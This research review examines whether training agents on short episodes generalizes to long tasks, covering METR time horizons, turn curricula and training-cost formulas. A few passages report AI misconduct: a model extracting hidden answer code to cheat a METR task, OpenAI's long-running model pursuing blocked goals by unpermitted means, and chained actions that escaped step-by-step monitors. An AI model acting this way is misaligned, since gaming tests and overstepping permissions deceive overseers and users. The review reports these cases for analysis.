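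That lead amounts to four of the 32 test puzzles, averaged over three evaluation runs. The pattern agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it. Evolution strategies also beat GRPO by an average of 8.3 points on maths and document questions that the model answered with tools, so their advantage may not come only from long horizons. Because Zheng and colleagues trained a separate model for each puzzle length, the experiment measures how hard it is to learn from long episodes but doesn't test whether short ones can replace them.

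### Perfect at four actions, lost at sixteen

An agent can master short tasks and still fail at longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate correct actions in workflows of four actions. The model then completed every four-action workflow in the test, but only 25% of eight-action workflows and none with sixteen. Four more training runs with different random seeds also reached a perfect score on the four-action workflows.

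The researchers also supplied the correct earlier actions and asked the model only for the next one, so that its own mistakes could not accumulate. Its accuracy after the fourth action was 68.8% in eight-action workflows and 50.4% in sixteen-action ones. If the model always gets the first four actions right, these figures predict that it will complete

0.688⁴ = 22% of eight-action workflows and 0.504¹² = 0.03% of sixteen-action workflows.

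Both predictions are close to the results. The model failed mainly because each decision became less accurate once the workflow passed the training length. Better recovery from mistakes would have helped, but it would not have prevented this drop in accuracy.

The contrast with Sudoku may arise because a Sudoku gets simpler as the player fills it in, whereas an agent in a longer workflow has to read more and larger outputs from its earlier actions. The experiment could not separate the effect of these outputs from that of the number of steps. It also used imitation learning, and reinforcement learning might have taught the agent a more general procedure.

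Training directly on workflows of the test length changed the result and did not require more example actions. For the models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, each training set contained 800 actions, split into 200 workflows of four actions, 100 of eight or 50 of sixteen. When good demonstrations already exist, a developer can therefore train on long tasks without using more actions. In reinforcement learning, though, the agent has to generate the long attempts itself, and most of them may fail.

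### Raising the turn limit in stages

Developers can raise an agent's turn limit during training, just as they raise token limits for reasoning models. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ScalingInter-RL. Training begins with a low limit on interactions, so the agent first learns basic skills and simple tasks it can finish quickly. Later stages raise the limit so the agent can plan, reconsider a failed approach and attempt harder tasks.

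Xi and colleagues describe this as a balance between exploitation (relying on methods that already work) and exploration (trying new ones). A weak agent given a high turn limit from the start can spend many turns acting aimlessly without learning which of them mattered. If the limit stays low throughout training, the agent may learn shortcuts that suit easy tasks and never practise the planning that hard tasks require. They report that agents trained in stages develop more varied behaviour and are less prone to collapse over long horizons.

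The training system was tested on web navigation, information searches, digital games, control of a simulated body and simulated science experiments. Open models such as Qwen-2.5-7B improved by an average of 33.65 points, and the trained agents matched or surpassed commercial models on 27 tasks. These figures include the effects of both the turn curriculum and reinforcement learning in general, so they don't show how much the curriculum contributed.

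As with the token curricula, the later stages train the agent at the higher limits, so the results don't show whether it would do as well at those limits without that training.

Long episodes also put more strain on the environment. Xi and colleagues found that a memory leak in one text-based game crashed training, and that a fault in a science simulator's clock made long attempts unstable. For web tasks, they added a way to reset each site after every episode, since changes from one attempt could affect the next. Training reasoning models on maths problems avoids these difficulties because it needs little more than a program to check the answer.

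### Learning when to stop

Training length also affects how long an agent persists. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Each agent trained on trajectories, or records of complete attempts, that were 4K, 8K, 12K or 16K tokens long. The 4K agent tended to give up too early, the 12K agent persisted productively, and the 16K agent often continued too long.

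On a task involving the text editor Vim, the 8K agent succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and took an average of 13.0 turns. The 16K agent succeeded in 3 of 8 and averaged 23.1 turns. With so few attempts, the difference in successes could easily be chance, but the near doubling in turns is harder to explain that way.

Failures on another task, writing a web scraper, suggest how persistence does harm. The 16K agent often produced a working program, then noticed a small formatting problem and either kept trying to fix it or broke the program with a new error. In one attempt, it repeated the same wrong diagnosis over several turns. In others, it stopped after a superficial check and left real errors in place, so training on long trajectories had not taught it to check its work well.

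The same persistence helped on tasks where the agent had to recover from setbacks. The 16K agent recovered best, but it did not distinguish between tasks that needed more work and tasks it had already finished.

Across all tasks, 89% of the 8K agent's successful attempts ended within 20 turns, compared with 81% for the 16K agent. Successful attempts averaged 10.8 turns for the 12K agent and 12.7 for the 16K agent. Some of the extra turns may be useful, because an agent that recovers from more setbacks will have more long successes. The Vim comparison is better evidence of wasted effort because it compares both agents on the same task.

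These results resemble Zavidnyi and colleagues' finding that a low token limit teaches a reasoning model to stop early. The opposite habit, continuing too long, wastes computation, and it may also lead an agent to overwrite a file that worked, whereas a reasoning model can still return to its earlier answer.

### Training on work that exceeds the context window

Some tasks are too long for an agent to train on in one piece. *KLong* (2026) addresses tasks that exceed both the usual context window and the usual time limit. It begins with trajectory splitting, which divides the record of a long attempt into shorter pieces for the model to imitate. The model can then learn from the late stages of a task without processing the entire history at once. Context folding also keeps each context short, but does so while the agent is working.

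Reinforcement learning follows, with time limits that rise in stages. A separate automated system called Research-Factory builds the training data and the rubrics for scoring attempts. Rubrics are useful because a long research task seldom has a single answer that a program can check, but training quality then depends on how well the rubrics describe good work.

The *KLong* agent substantially outperformed strong baselines on very long tasks and also improved on other coding tasks. Both stages of its training used material from long tasks, so its results don't show that short tasks alone would have been enough. Splitting a long attempt shortens each training example, but someone must first obtain a long attempt worth imitating.

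## What deployed systems show about tasks lasting hours

Most experiments on length generalization use small models and artificial tasks. Commercial models now complete software tasks that take a skilled person a working day or more. If their developers trained them mostly on much shorter episodes, these systems would be strong evidence that training on short episodes carries over to long tasks. But in the published results, task length is the time a person would need, and developers say very little about how long their training episodes were.

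### METR's measurements

The standard record of progress is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates as it tests new models. The 50% time horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a roughly 200-fold increase. It was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used.

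METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. That estimate is extrapolated from Anthropic's own capability index, not measured on timed tasks.

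The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

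Cheating can also raise a measured horizon, because a model that exploits the test can pass a long task without doing the work. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

### What separates the tasks a model can do from those it can't

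If a model's per-step accuracy were constant, its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) relayed METR's original figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. With constant accuracy, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. Naam gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for the early Mythos Preview. Its ratio is at least four, which corresponds to a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours.

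METR's breakdown of GPT-5's results suggests that the wide ratio comes at least partly from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success on every task in this range, about 3% of them would show six successes or six failures (2 × 0.5⁶), compared with the roughly two-thirds that METR found.

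GPT-5 could evidently finish a two-hour task reliably when it had the skills the task required. Some of the growth in time horizons may therefore come from new skills, such as using a particular tool or recognizing a type of bug. A model could learn many of these skills in short episodes and then pass long tasks it used to fail, without getting better at handling length itself.

### How long is a twelve-hour task for a model?

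According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and need to look up less.

METR doesn't publish exact running times, so any conversion to tokens is rough. One can start from the reading speed behind Cotra's subjective seconds, which is three or four words per second. One can also assume that "several times faster" means four times, so a 12-hour task takes three hours, and that the model writes 50 tokens per second throughout.

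A third estimate comes from AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), a talk by Ross and Chengxi Taylor, who run the reinforcement learning company General Reasoning. Chengxi Taylor guessed that the decade of work behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would amount to tens or even hundreds of billions of tokens. At 2,000 working hours a year, 10 to 100 billion tokens over ten years is 0.5 to 5 million per hour.

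| Basis for the conversion | Tokens in a 12-hour task |
|---|---|
| Human reading speed | about 200,000 |
| Three hours of continuous writing at 50 tokens per second | about 540,000 |
| Taylor's guess about Fermat's Last Theorem | 6 to 60 million |

At the low end, the task is only twice as long as the average response in the competitive-programming study that trained on about 100,000 tokens per attempt, and it would fit in a context window of a million tokens. At the high end, it would fill 6 to 60 such windows, and the agent would need compaction to finish it.

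Running time also matters, because a developer must wait for attempts to finish. Chengxi Taylor described a common way to reduce the wait, which is to update the model on finished attempts while others are still running. The model version that produces the unfinished attempts then falls behind the latest one, and in her company's experience a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable. This allows an update about every 22 minutes if attempts take three hours, but only every 42 hours if they take two weeks. At that rate, 100 updates would take nearly six months.

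Developers could therefore have trained on full-length tasks like those in METR's suite. Models could have achieved the results in the series up to 16 hours without extrapolating from shorter training episodes, though some extrapolation may have occurred.

### Several causes of one curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. These improvements could come from reinforcement learning on long or short episodes, or from a better base model.

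Short, easy episodes alone were probably not enough, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task once all its attempts succeed. To keep improving, it needs longer tasks, or short ones that are hard for other reasons. Maths and programming offer plenty of hard short problems, so it doesn't follow that developers used longer episodes.

The harness, which METR calls a scaffold, also affects the result. METR chooses one for each model and adjusts it on a separate set of tasks before the main test. For OpenAI's o1, for example, METR slightly modified its usual scaffold, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A scaffold that handles a full context window better could raise a model's measured horizon without any change in the model's training.

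*How to game the METR plot* is more sceptical, arguing that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves even one more task is almost certain to continue the exponential trend. A developer could then extend the trend by training on the topics in the suite. The essay suggests that low accuracy on tasks of two to four hours might reflect Anthropic's reluctance to train on cybersecurity. If so, that part of the curve depends on which subjects developers choose to train on.

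### What developers disclose about training length

The distribution of training episode lengths would help separate these causes, but developers of frontier models don't publish it. They also withhold other details of their research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

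The remaining evidence is a handful of remarks. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that developers would not do reinforcement learning over one-year trajectories, and put the likely limit at "a week or a month at most". This was his opinion about what developers might do, which is weaker evidence than a report of what they have done.

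Even the lower figure is long compared with METR's tasks. If Shah meant a week of running time, and agents work four times as fast as people, one episode could cover about 670 hours of human work, or about four months full-time. If he meant a week of human work, the episode might run for only ten hours.

A remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points towards limited generalization. Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* quotes him explaining why models often do worse with long contexts. Amodei said that training a model at a short context length and then serving it at a long one may cause "these degradations". Patel, who interviewed Amodei on his podcast, takes this as a hint that short-horizon training doesn't necessarily produce long-horizon performance, but admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei was talking about the context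 window, and an agent that uses compaction can work on a long task without a very long context.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company trained for long-running tasks and that disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI does not give the length of the training episodes, but it evidently did not rely on short ones alone.

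Ross Taylor's account of his work at Meta also suggests that room for longer reasoning mattered. His team applied reinforcement learning to the reasoning of Llama 2, which had a context window of about 4,000 tokens. The model got better at maths but didn't learn to reconsider its work or benefit from more thinking. DeepSeek later succeeded with a similar idea, which Taylor credits to better base models, more computation for reinforcement learning, and larger context windows, though he can't say how much each contributed.

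Given these remarks, developers probably lengthened training as their models took on longer tasks. The remarks don't show that every increase in the time horizon required longer training, and neither of the Taylors claims this.

### The bet on many checkable tasks

Patel describes the opposite expectation as the big research bet of the AI companies. On this view, a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will learn general problem-solving skills, including how to make progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. The individual training tasks could be quite short. The model would learn from them to recognize when an approach has failed, choose another and keep track of what remains, and these habits would carry over to longer tasks.

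Patel doubts that this will be enough, partly because a training task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that resets each time. A thousand agents can each get an identical copy of a software project and try to add the same feature, but they can't all go through the same checkout on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Patel thinks this helps explain why agents have improved more slowly at using ordinary websites and programs than at coding, even though success is easy to check.

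Developers can train agents on resettable copies of popular websites, but nobody can make a resettable copy of the world in which an agent builds a business or wins an election, and the result may take years to arrive. Training on full-length episodes of such tasks is impractical, so the ability to do them has to come from generalization from shorter ones.

In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) infers from the companies' spending that models will not soon be able to learn skills on the job. The companies pay for environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which would be pointless if models could soon learn such things at work. He considers the reply that it is cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it again, and accepts it for browsers and terminals, but not for the many skills specific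 to one company. His inference concerns generalization from one skill to another, so a company could buy hundreds of environments to cover more skills and still rely on generalization from short tasks to long ones.

### Results on work that is harder to check

If training on short tasks generalizes broadly, models should also be improving at work that looks less like their training. METR's November update included such tasks. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So some improvement is carrying over to work without an automatic check, though models are improving more slowly there than at coding.

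Chengxi Taylor reported that every frontier model lost money on average in KellyBench, a simulation in which agents build models to bet on a season of English Premier League football. She blames the industry's focus on coding and procedural tasks, with too few open-ended tasks and too little realism. But people also find it hard to make money against a betting market, so the losses are weak evidence that the length of the season was the problem.

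Records from inside AI companies are more informative about length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, doubling the task length reduced success from 46% to 35%, whereas the compounding formula predicts a drop to 21%. Success also improved by a larger factor on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones (2.7 compared with 2). Greater reliability at each step would produce this difference even if the agents had not become better at generalizing.

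The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, which can take many hours but require few decisions. They succeeded at 35% of tasks that involved launching a run and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from METR's series are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

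Some of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the project. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, but that would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. METR's tasks are also self-contained and precisely specified, with success criteria that a program can check, and its own research found that agents do worse on messier work. Developers need the same features in training tasks, so METR's suite probably favours the skills that reinforcement learning teaches best. If so, its time horizons are better evidence about long tasks of that kind than about long tasks in general.

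### Instructions that fade over long runs

Models also learn in training what they must not do, and those limits have to hold over long tasks. During limited internal use of its long-running model, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. When the model met a restriction, it often kept trying, sometimes in ways it had no permission to use, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI paused access to the model while it built new evaluations and safeguards.

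Longer runs would reveal more violations even if a model's behaviour never changed. A model with a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule each hour would almost always pass a one-hour test, but would break a rule in about 15% of week-long runs. OpenAI's account suggests that the risk also grows during a run, because its models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts. Behaviour learned in shorter episodes did not fully carry over, and OpenAI had to train the models specifically to remember instructions, which kept them aligned for longer.

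A violation can also be spread over many steps. OpenAI found that actions that each looked acceptable could together lead to something the user would never have approved. A test that ends after a few actions, or a monitor that checks them one at a time, can't catch this. The company's new monitor follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed low severity. It did not publish rates, so readers can't tell how quickly compliance declined as runs got longer.

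Shah sees weak generalization as partly reassuring, because a model trained on week-long episodes would probably learn to seek a high score within the week, by cheating if necessary, and not develop ambitions that extend over years. He acknowledges that no argument rules out short-term deception generalizing to longer tasks. OpenAI's experience doesn't settle whether models develop long-term goals, because a model can persist for days at a task someone gave it without having such goals. It does show that developers can't infer from short tests how a model will treat its instructions after days of work.

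## What generalization across length does to estimates of training cost

If a model had to train on episodes as long as the tasks it will later do, the cost of training would rise at least in proportion to their length. Cotra built this into her forecast as a single number, the effective horizon length. But a model that learns much of what it needs from short episodes trains on episodes of many lengths, and the cost depends on how many of each length it needs.

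### Cotra's formula

Cotra estimates the computation for a training run as a product:

training compute = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which the model handles as much data as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length, or the number of subjective seconds in one data point. K·P^α is the number of data points, where P is the number of parameters (the numbers a network learns) and K and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with model size. Cotra's worked example uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so a model with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as many data points.

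That example is the model that learns unfamiliar video games. With 3 billion parameters, it needs 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8, or about 65 billion data points. Each lasts an hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds, and the model performs 10^11 operations in each of those seconds. The product is about 2 × 10^25 operations. (Cotra's printed calculation has 10^11 in place of the parameter count, but her total matches 3 billion.)

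Cotra's central values for a transformative model are 3 × 10^14 parameters and 10^16 operations per subjective second, which is ten times her estimate for the human brain. The table lists the three ranges she considered for H as they appear in Epoch AI's guide to the forecast, with her own medians and weights.

| Version | Range of H | Median H | Median training compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
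| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 | 15% |

The remaining 35% went to other ways of estimating the compute, such as counting the operations in all animal brains throughout evolution, and to the chance that every estimate was too low.

The long version needs ten million times as much compute as the short one, although the model is the same. At Cotra's optimistic price for 2020, even the short version would have cost about $100 trillion. Her forecast therefore depended on H and on how fast compute would get cheaper and algorithms more efficient.

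H also covers more than task duration. Cotra's full definition, which AI Futures Project quotes, includes how rare and noisy the feedback is, how much luck affects the outcome, and whether some rare inputs matter a lot. Shortening episodes does not reduce the effect of luck, for example.

### Horizon length in a scaling experiment

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested whether the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the horizon. They used a simple task so that they could change the horizon and nothing else. The agent sees a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and gets a reward of 1 if it names the digit correctly. Each digit is chosen at random, so an answer never affects what comes later.

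The horizon in this experiment is a setting of the learning algorithm, not a property of the task. Hilton and colleagues changed it through the discount rate, γ, which determines how much credit an action gets for later rewards:

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

A reward that arrives t steps after an action counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. With a horizon h of 1, γ is 0, and each answer gets credit only for its own reward. With h = 256, the longest horizon in the experiment, γ is 0.992, and each answer also gets credit for rewards hundreds of steps later that it did not affect. This adds noise to the updates.

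The researchers show that the noise has two parts, one that belongs to the task itself and one that grows with h. The number of samples the agent needs to reach a given accuracy is then approximately

samples = a + b × h.

Suppose that a is 10,000 and b is 100. The agent needs 10,100 samples at h = 1, 20,000 at h = 100 and 1,010,000 at h = 10,000. The first hundredfold increase in the horizon roughly doubles the number of samples, while the second multiplies it by about 50. Cotra's proportional rule is a good approximation only when the horizon is long enough that b × h is much larger than a.

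When Hilton and colleagues counted the samples needed to reach 99% accuracy, the results followed this formula closely, though less so for short horizons and large models. They also found that a longer horizon mostly changes the scaling law's coefficient rather than its exponent, so it multiplies the compute for models of every size by a similar factor. This supports Cotra's decision to treat H as a separate multiplier. The fitted exponent did change somewhat at long horizons, but the larger models had not trained long enough there for a reliable measurement.

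Because part of the cost, a, is fixed, a proportional rule overestimates the cost of moderately long horizons. Other features of the experiment could make the rule underestimate the cost of real tasks. The agent gets a reward at every step, so longer horizons don't make rewards rarer, and the agent never has to explore. With an outcome reward, longer episodes provide fewer rewards for the same amount of work. *Agentic ESOpt* calculates that the total number of turns needed for an equally clear signal grows with the square of the episode's length.

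*Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training agents, cites the coefficient result in support of interaction limits that adapt to the agent's competence instead of a fixed maximum. The result gives a reason to use shorter limits, since long episodes take more compute. But Hilton and colleagues did not study curricula, so their result is not direct evidence that adaptive limits work.

### Epoch's review of the horizon length hypothesis

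*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* examines whether horizon length can predict training compute in practice. The hypothesis is that compute depends on the task's horizon length and on model size raised to a power that is the same for all tasks. The paper tentatively concludes that the hypothesis cannot yield a usable compute estimate for transformative AI.

The main objection to the formula is that it assumes a model learns a task by practising that task from the start. A developer can instead begin with a related task or easier versions, so that the full horizon applies only to the rest of training. Using the final task's horizon for all of training then overestimates the cost. Developers already train language models this way. In pretraining, each data point is a single token, while later reinforcement learning from human ratings has a longer horizon. The review suggests calculating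 each phase's compute from its own horizon, but its author had not tested this.

A task's horizon is also hard to determine. In a comment below the review, the author argues that a person learning to run a company probably gets much of the relevant feedback in far less than months. A manager may find out within the hour whether an explanation was clear, and within a week whether a new hire can do the job. But nobody knows how to divide the work into such feedback loops or how much each one matters. The author advises keeping a broad range like Cotra's and leaning towards its shorter end.

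Researchers also can't easily settle the matter by measurement. Published exponents differ widely, and the review notes that those from OpenAI's early experiments on language were probably wrong. More recently, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) found laws for two game environments that accurately predicted the results of training runs with up to 100 times as much compute. But a forecast comparing Cotra's short and long versions has to extrapolate much further.

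### Adding up episodes of different lengths

Once training mixes several lengths, a sum can replace the single horizon:

training time = n₁ × L₁ + n₂ × L₂ + n₃ × L₃ + …

Here n₁ is the number of episodes of length L₁, and so on. Multiplying the total by the compute per hour gives the cost.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the sum. Suppose a model needs a million episodes to learn to do eight-hour tasks. If every episode lasts eight hours, training takes 8 million hours of experience. If 990,000 of the episodes last six minutes and only 10,000 last eight hours, training takes

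990,000 × 0.1 + 10,000 × 8 = 179,000 hours,

which is about 45 times less. The table shows how the saving depends on the share of long episodes.

| Share of episodes that last eight hours | Total hours | Saving | Share of hours spent in long episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8,000,000 | none | 100% |
| 50% | 4,050,000 | 2-fold | 99% |
| 10% | 890,000 | 9-fold | 90% |
| 1% | 179,000 | 45-fold | 45% |
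| 0.1% | 107,900 | 74-fold | 7% |
| 0% | 100,000 | 80-fold | 0% |

Reducing the share of long episodes from 100% to 1% saves about 99% of the hours that eliminating them would save. Removing the remaining long episodes would save only another 79,000 hours, because short episodes at that point account for more than half of the total.

The calculation assumes that short episodes can replace long ones one for one. If the model needed ten times as many short episodes to make up for the missing long ones, the mixture with 10,000 long episodes would take 1.07 million hours, and the saving would fall from 45-fold to about 7-fold.

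It also assumes that every hour takes the same compute. In a single growing context, later tokens need more attention, so long episodes take more compute per hour and replacing them with short ones saves more. Working in chunks, as Delethink does, largely removes this difference. Long episodes spent mostly waiting take less compute per hour, so replacing them saves less. Cotra points out that an agent may only need to act at the beginning of an episode and then let the consequences play out. An agent that spends ten minutes setting up an eight-hour simulation uses little more compute than one that works for ten minutes and stops, provided the simulation takes little compute to run.

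### How quickly long episodes must become rarer

Making only a fixed share of episodes long saves a lot of compute, but the compute needed still rises with the length of the task. Suppose the 10,000 long episodes each last a working month, or 167 hours, and the other 990,000 still last six minutes. Training takes about 1.77 million hours, 94% of them in the month-long episodes. If the long episodes last two months instead, the total nearly doubles. It would keep rising like this unless the model needed fewer long episodes as they got longer.

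Cotra described one way this might happen. In her model, a fraction q of the data points last one second, a fraction q of the rest last 10 seconds, a fraction q of those still remaining last 100 seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The average data point lasts 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8.

Even in the case that takes less time, the longest data points account for more than half of the total time, although only about one in two million is that long. Each step up in length leaves a fifth as many data points but makes each ten times as long, so the time spent on them doubles. The time per step stops growing only if q is at least 0.9, which means that tasks ten times as long need at most a tenth as many examples.

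Cotra gave reasons why long examples might become rare this quickly. One is that a long behaviour can be simple. She imagined an agent that has to learn to control a complicated body and is rewarded if it moves left for 10,000 steps. Walking is hard to learn, but the agent gets quick feedback on it. Testing "keep going left" takes many steps, but the rule is easy to represent, so the agent might learn it from a few long episodes. Another reason is that people can judge actions by their likely consequences and reward them early, as adults praise a child for brushing its teeth long before a dentist checks them. Progressive point matching does something similar for maths proofs.

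Cotra also described the opposite possibility, in which 1% or 10% of the data has to be long because the crucial skill is learning new things over months or years. If 1% of the data points last a year, the average length is at least 3.65 days, however short the others are. She favoured this view when she began her investigation, but was very uncertain by the end.

### What the experiments imply about the share

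Published experiments suggest that the share of training episodes that must be long ranges from zero to more than half, depending on the task. MemAgent kept most of its accuracy on documents almost 60 times as long as those in its training. For tasks like this, where every segment looks much the same to the model, the necessary share may be close to zero. The agent that imitated four-action workflows completed no sixteen-action workflows, so it needed at least some longer examples.

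Nearly three-fifths of DeepScaleR's attempts came after its first, shortest stage. In the illustration, that share of longer attempts would save only 40% of the hours. But the developers were not looking for the smallest share that worked, so three-fifths is an upper limit on the share the model needed. *H1* came closer to measuring the smallest share. It found that cutting the longest chains from a quarter of the examples to a sixteenth only slightly reduced the model's accuracy on those chains.

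None of these experiments measured how accuracy on long tasks changes as the share of long episodes falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% when those episodes are 80 times as long as the short ones. The longest chains in *H1*'s comparison had only four problems. The experiments also didn't measure whether a model needs fewer long episodes as those episodes get longer. If it does, training cost would rise more slowly than in proportion to length.

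Researchers still need to measure how well training on short tasks generalizes to longer ones, because developers' current practice doesn't show this. AI Futures Project guessed that training was perhaps 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. Even if that guess was right, the mix reflects which tasks are cheap to run and easy to grade, and the models trained on it still struggled with long tasks.

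### One bit per episode

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord argues that long episodes will remain expensive because a model learns so little from each one. He compares how much information a model receives in different kinds of training, measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip.

In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a well-trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of training. An outcome reward that only distinguishes success from failure provides at most one bit per episode. If a chain of thought has more than 10,000 tokens, that is less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For agents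 on the longest tasks they can manage, Ord assumes about a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than one bit per million tokens.

This relationship is much the same as the one in Cotra's formula. If a skill takes 1,000 bits to learn, the model needs at least 10 million tokens when episodes are 10,000 tokens long, and at least a billion when they are a million tokens long. The shorter episodes can supply the same number of bits with a hundredth of the tokens, provided they contain the relevant information.

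The short tasks also have to be hard enough. The reward provides a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. At 99% success, it provides about 0.08 bits on average, because success is nearly certain. Ord notes that replacing long episodes with short tasks could therefore fail if the model already does those tasks well. In the illustration, 990,000 easy six-minute episodes might teach the model almost nothing.

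Ord gives several reasons for caution. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may fall short of the limit in pretraining too. A developer can also give partial credit, and a score with eight equally likely levels carries up to three bits instead of one. Some information is also much more useful than the rest. For example, the exact wording of a hasty forum post takes many bits to specify but is of little use. One commenter on his work made the related objection that very few of the bits in OpenAI's o3 can have come from reinforcement learning, yet o3 was clearly much more capable than GPT-4o, the company's earlier model.

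So a developer can't tell from the number of bits how much ability a training run will add. Ord suggests that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skills, which would explain why reasoning models succeed despite the low information rate. If he is right, training on long programming tasks won't help a model much with long legal ones, so a developer may need separate long episodes for each kind of work.

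### More training or longer answers

Ord's other argument is about how performance improves as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares it with spending more on inference, the computation a finished model uses to produce an answer. He concludes that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. In general,

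increase in training = (increase in inference)².

*How well does RL scale* argues that ten times as much reinforcement learning matches about three times as much inference. It also cites estimates that 100 times as much pretraining matches about 1,000 times as much inference. At the first ratio, matching that 100-fold increase in pretraining would require a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

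Ord infers that most further gains will come from letting models write more tokens. The cost of such gains recurs, because a company pays for a long answer every time someone asks for one, whereas it pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users.

The estimate comes mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does to produce the same gain. Ord found broadly similar results when he compared o1 with o3 and o3 with GPT-5.

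In the comments on Ord's essay, one reader objected that low information per token can't by itself explain the shallower slope. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining, every result would take more compute, but each further tenfold increase would still bring the same gain. The slope changes only if training becomes less efficient as it goes on. Ord agreed that his explanation didn't quite account for the slope.

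The discussion identified one cause that would change the slope, which is that episodes get longer during training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If length grows as the number of steps raised to the power k, total compute grows as

(number of steps)^(k + 1).

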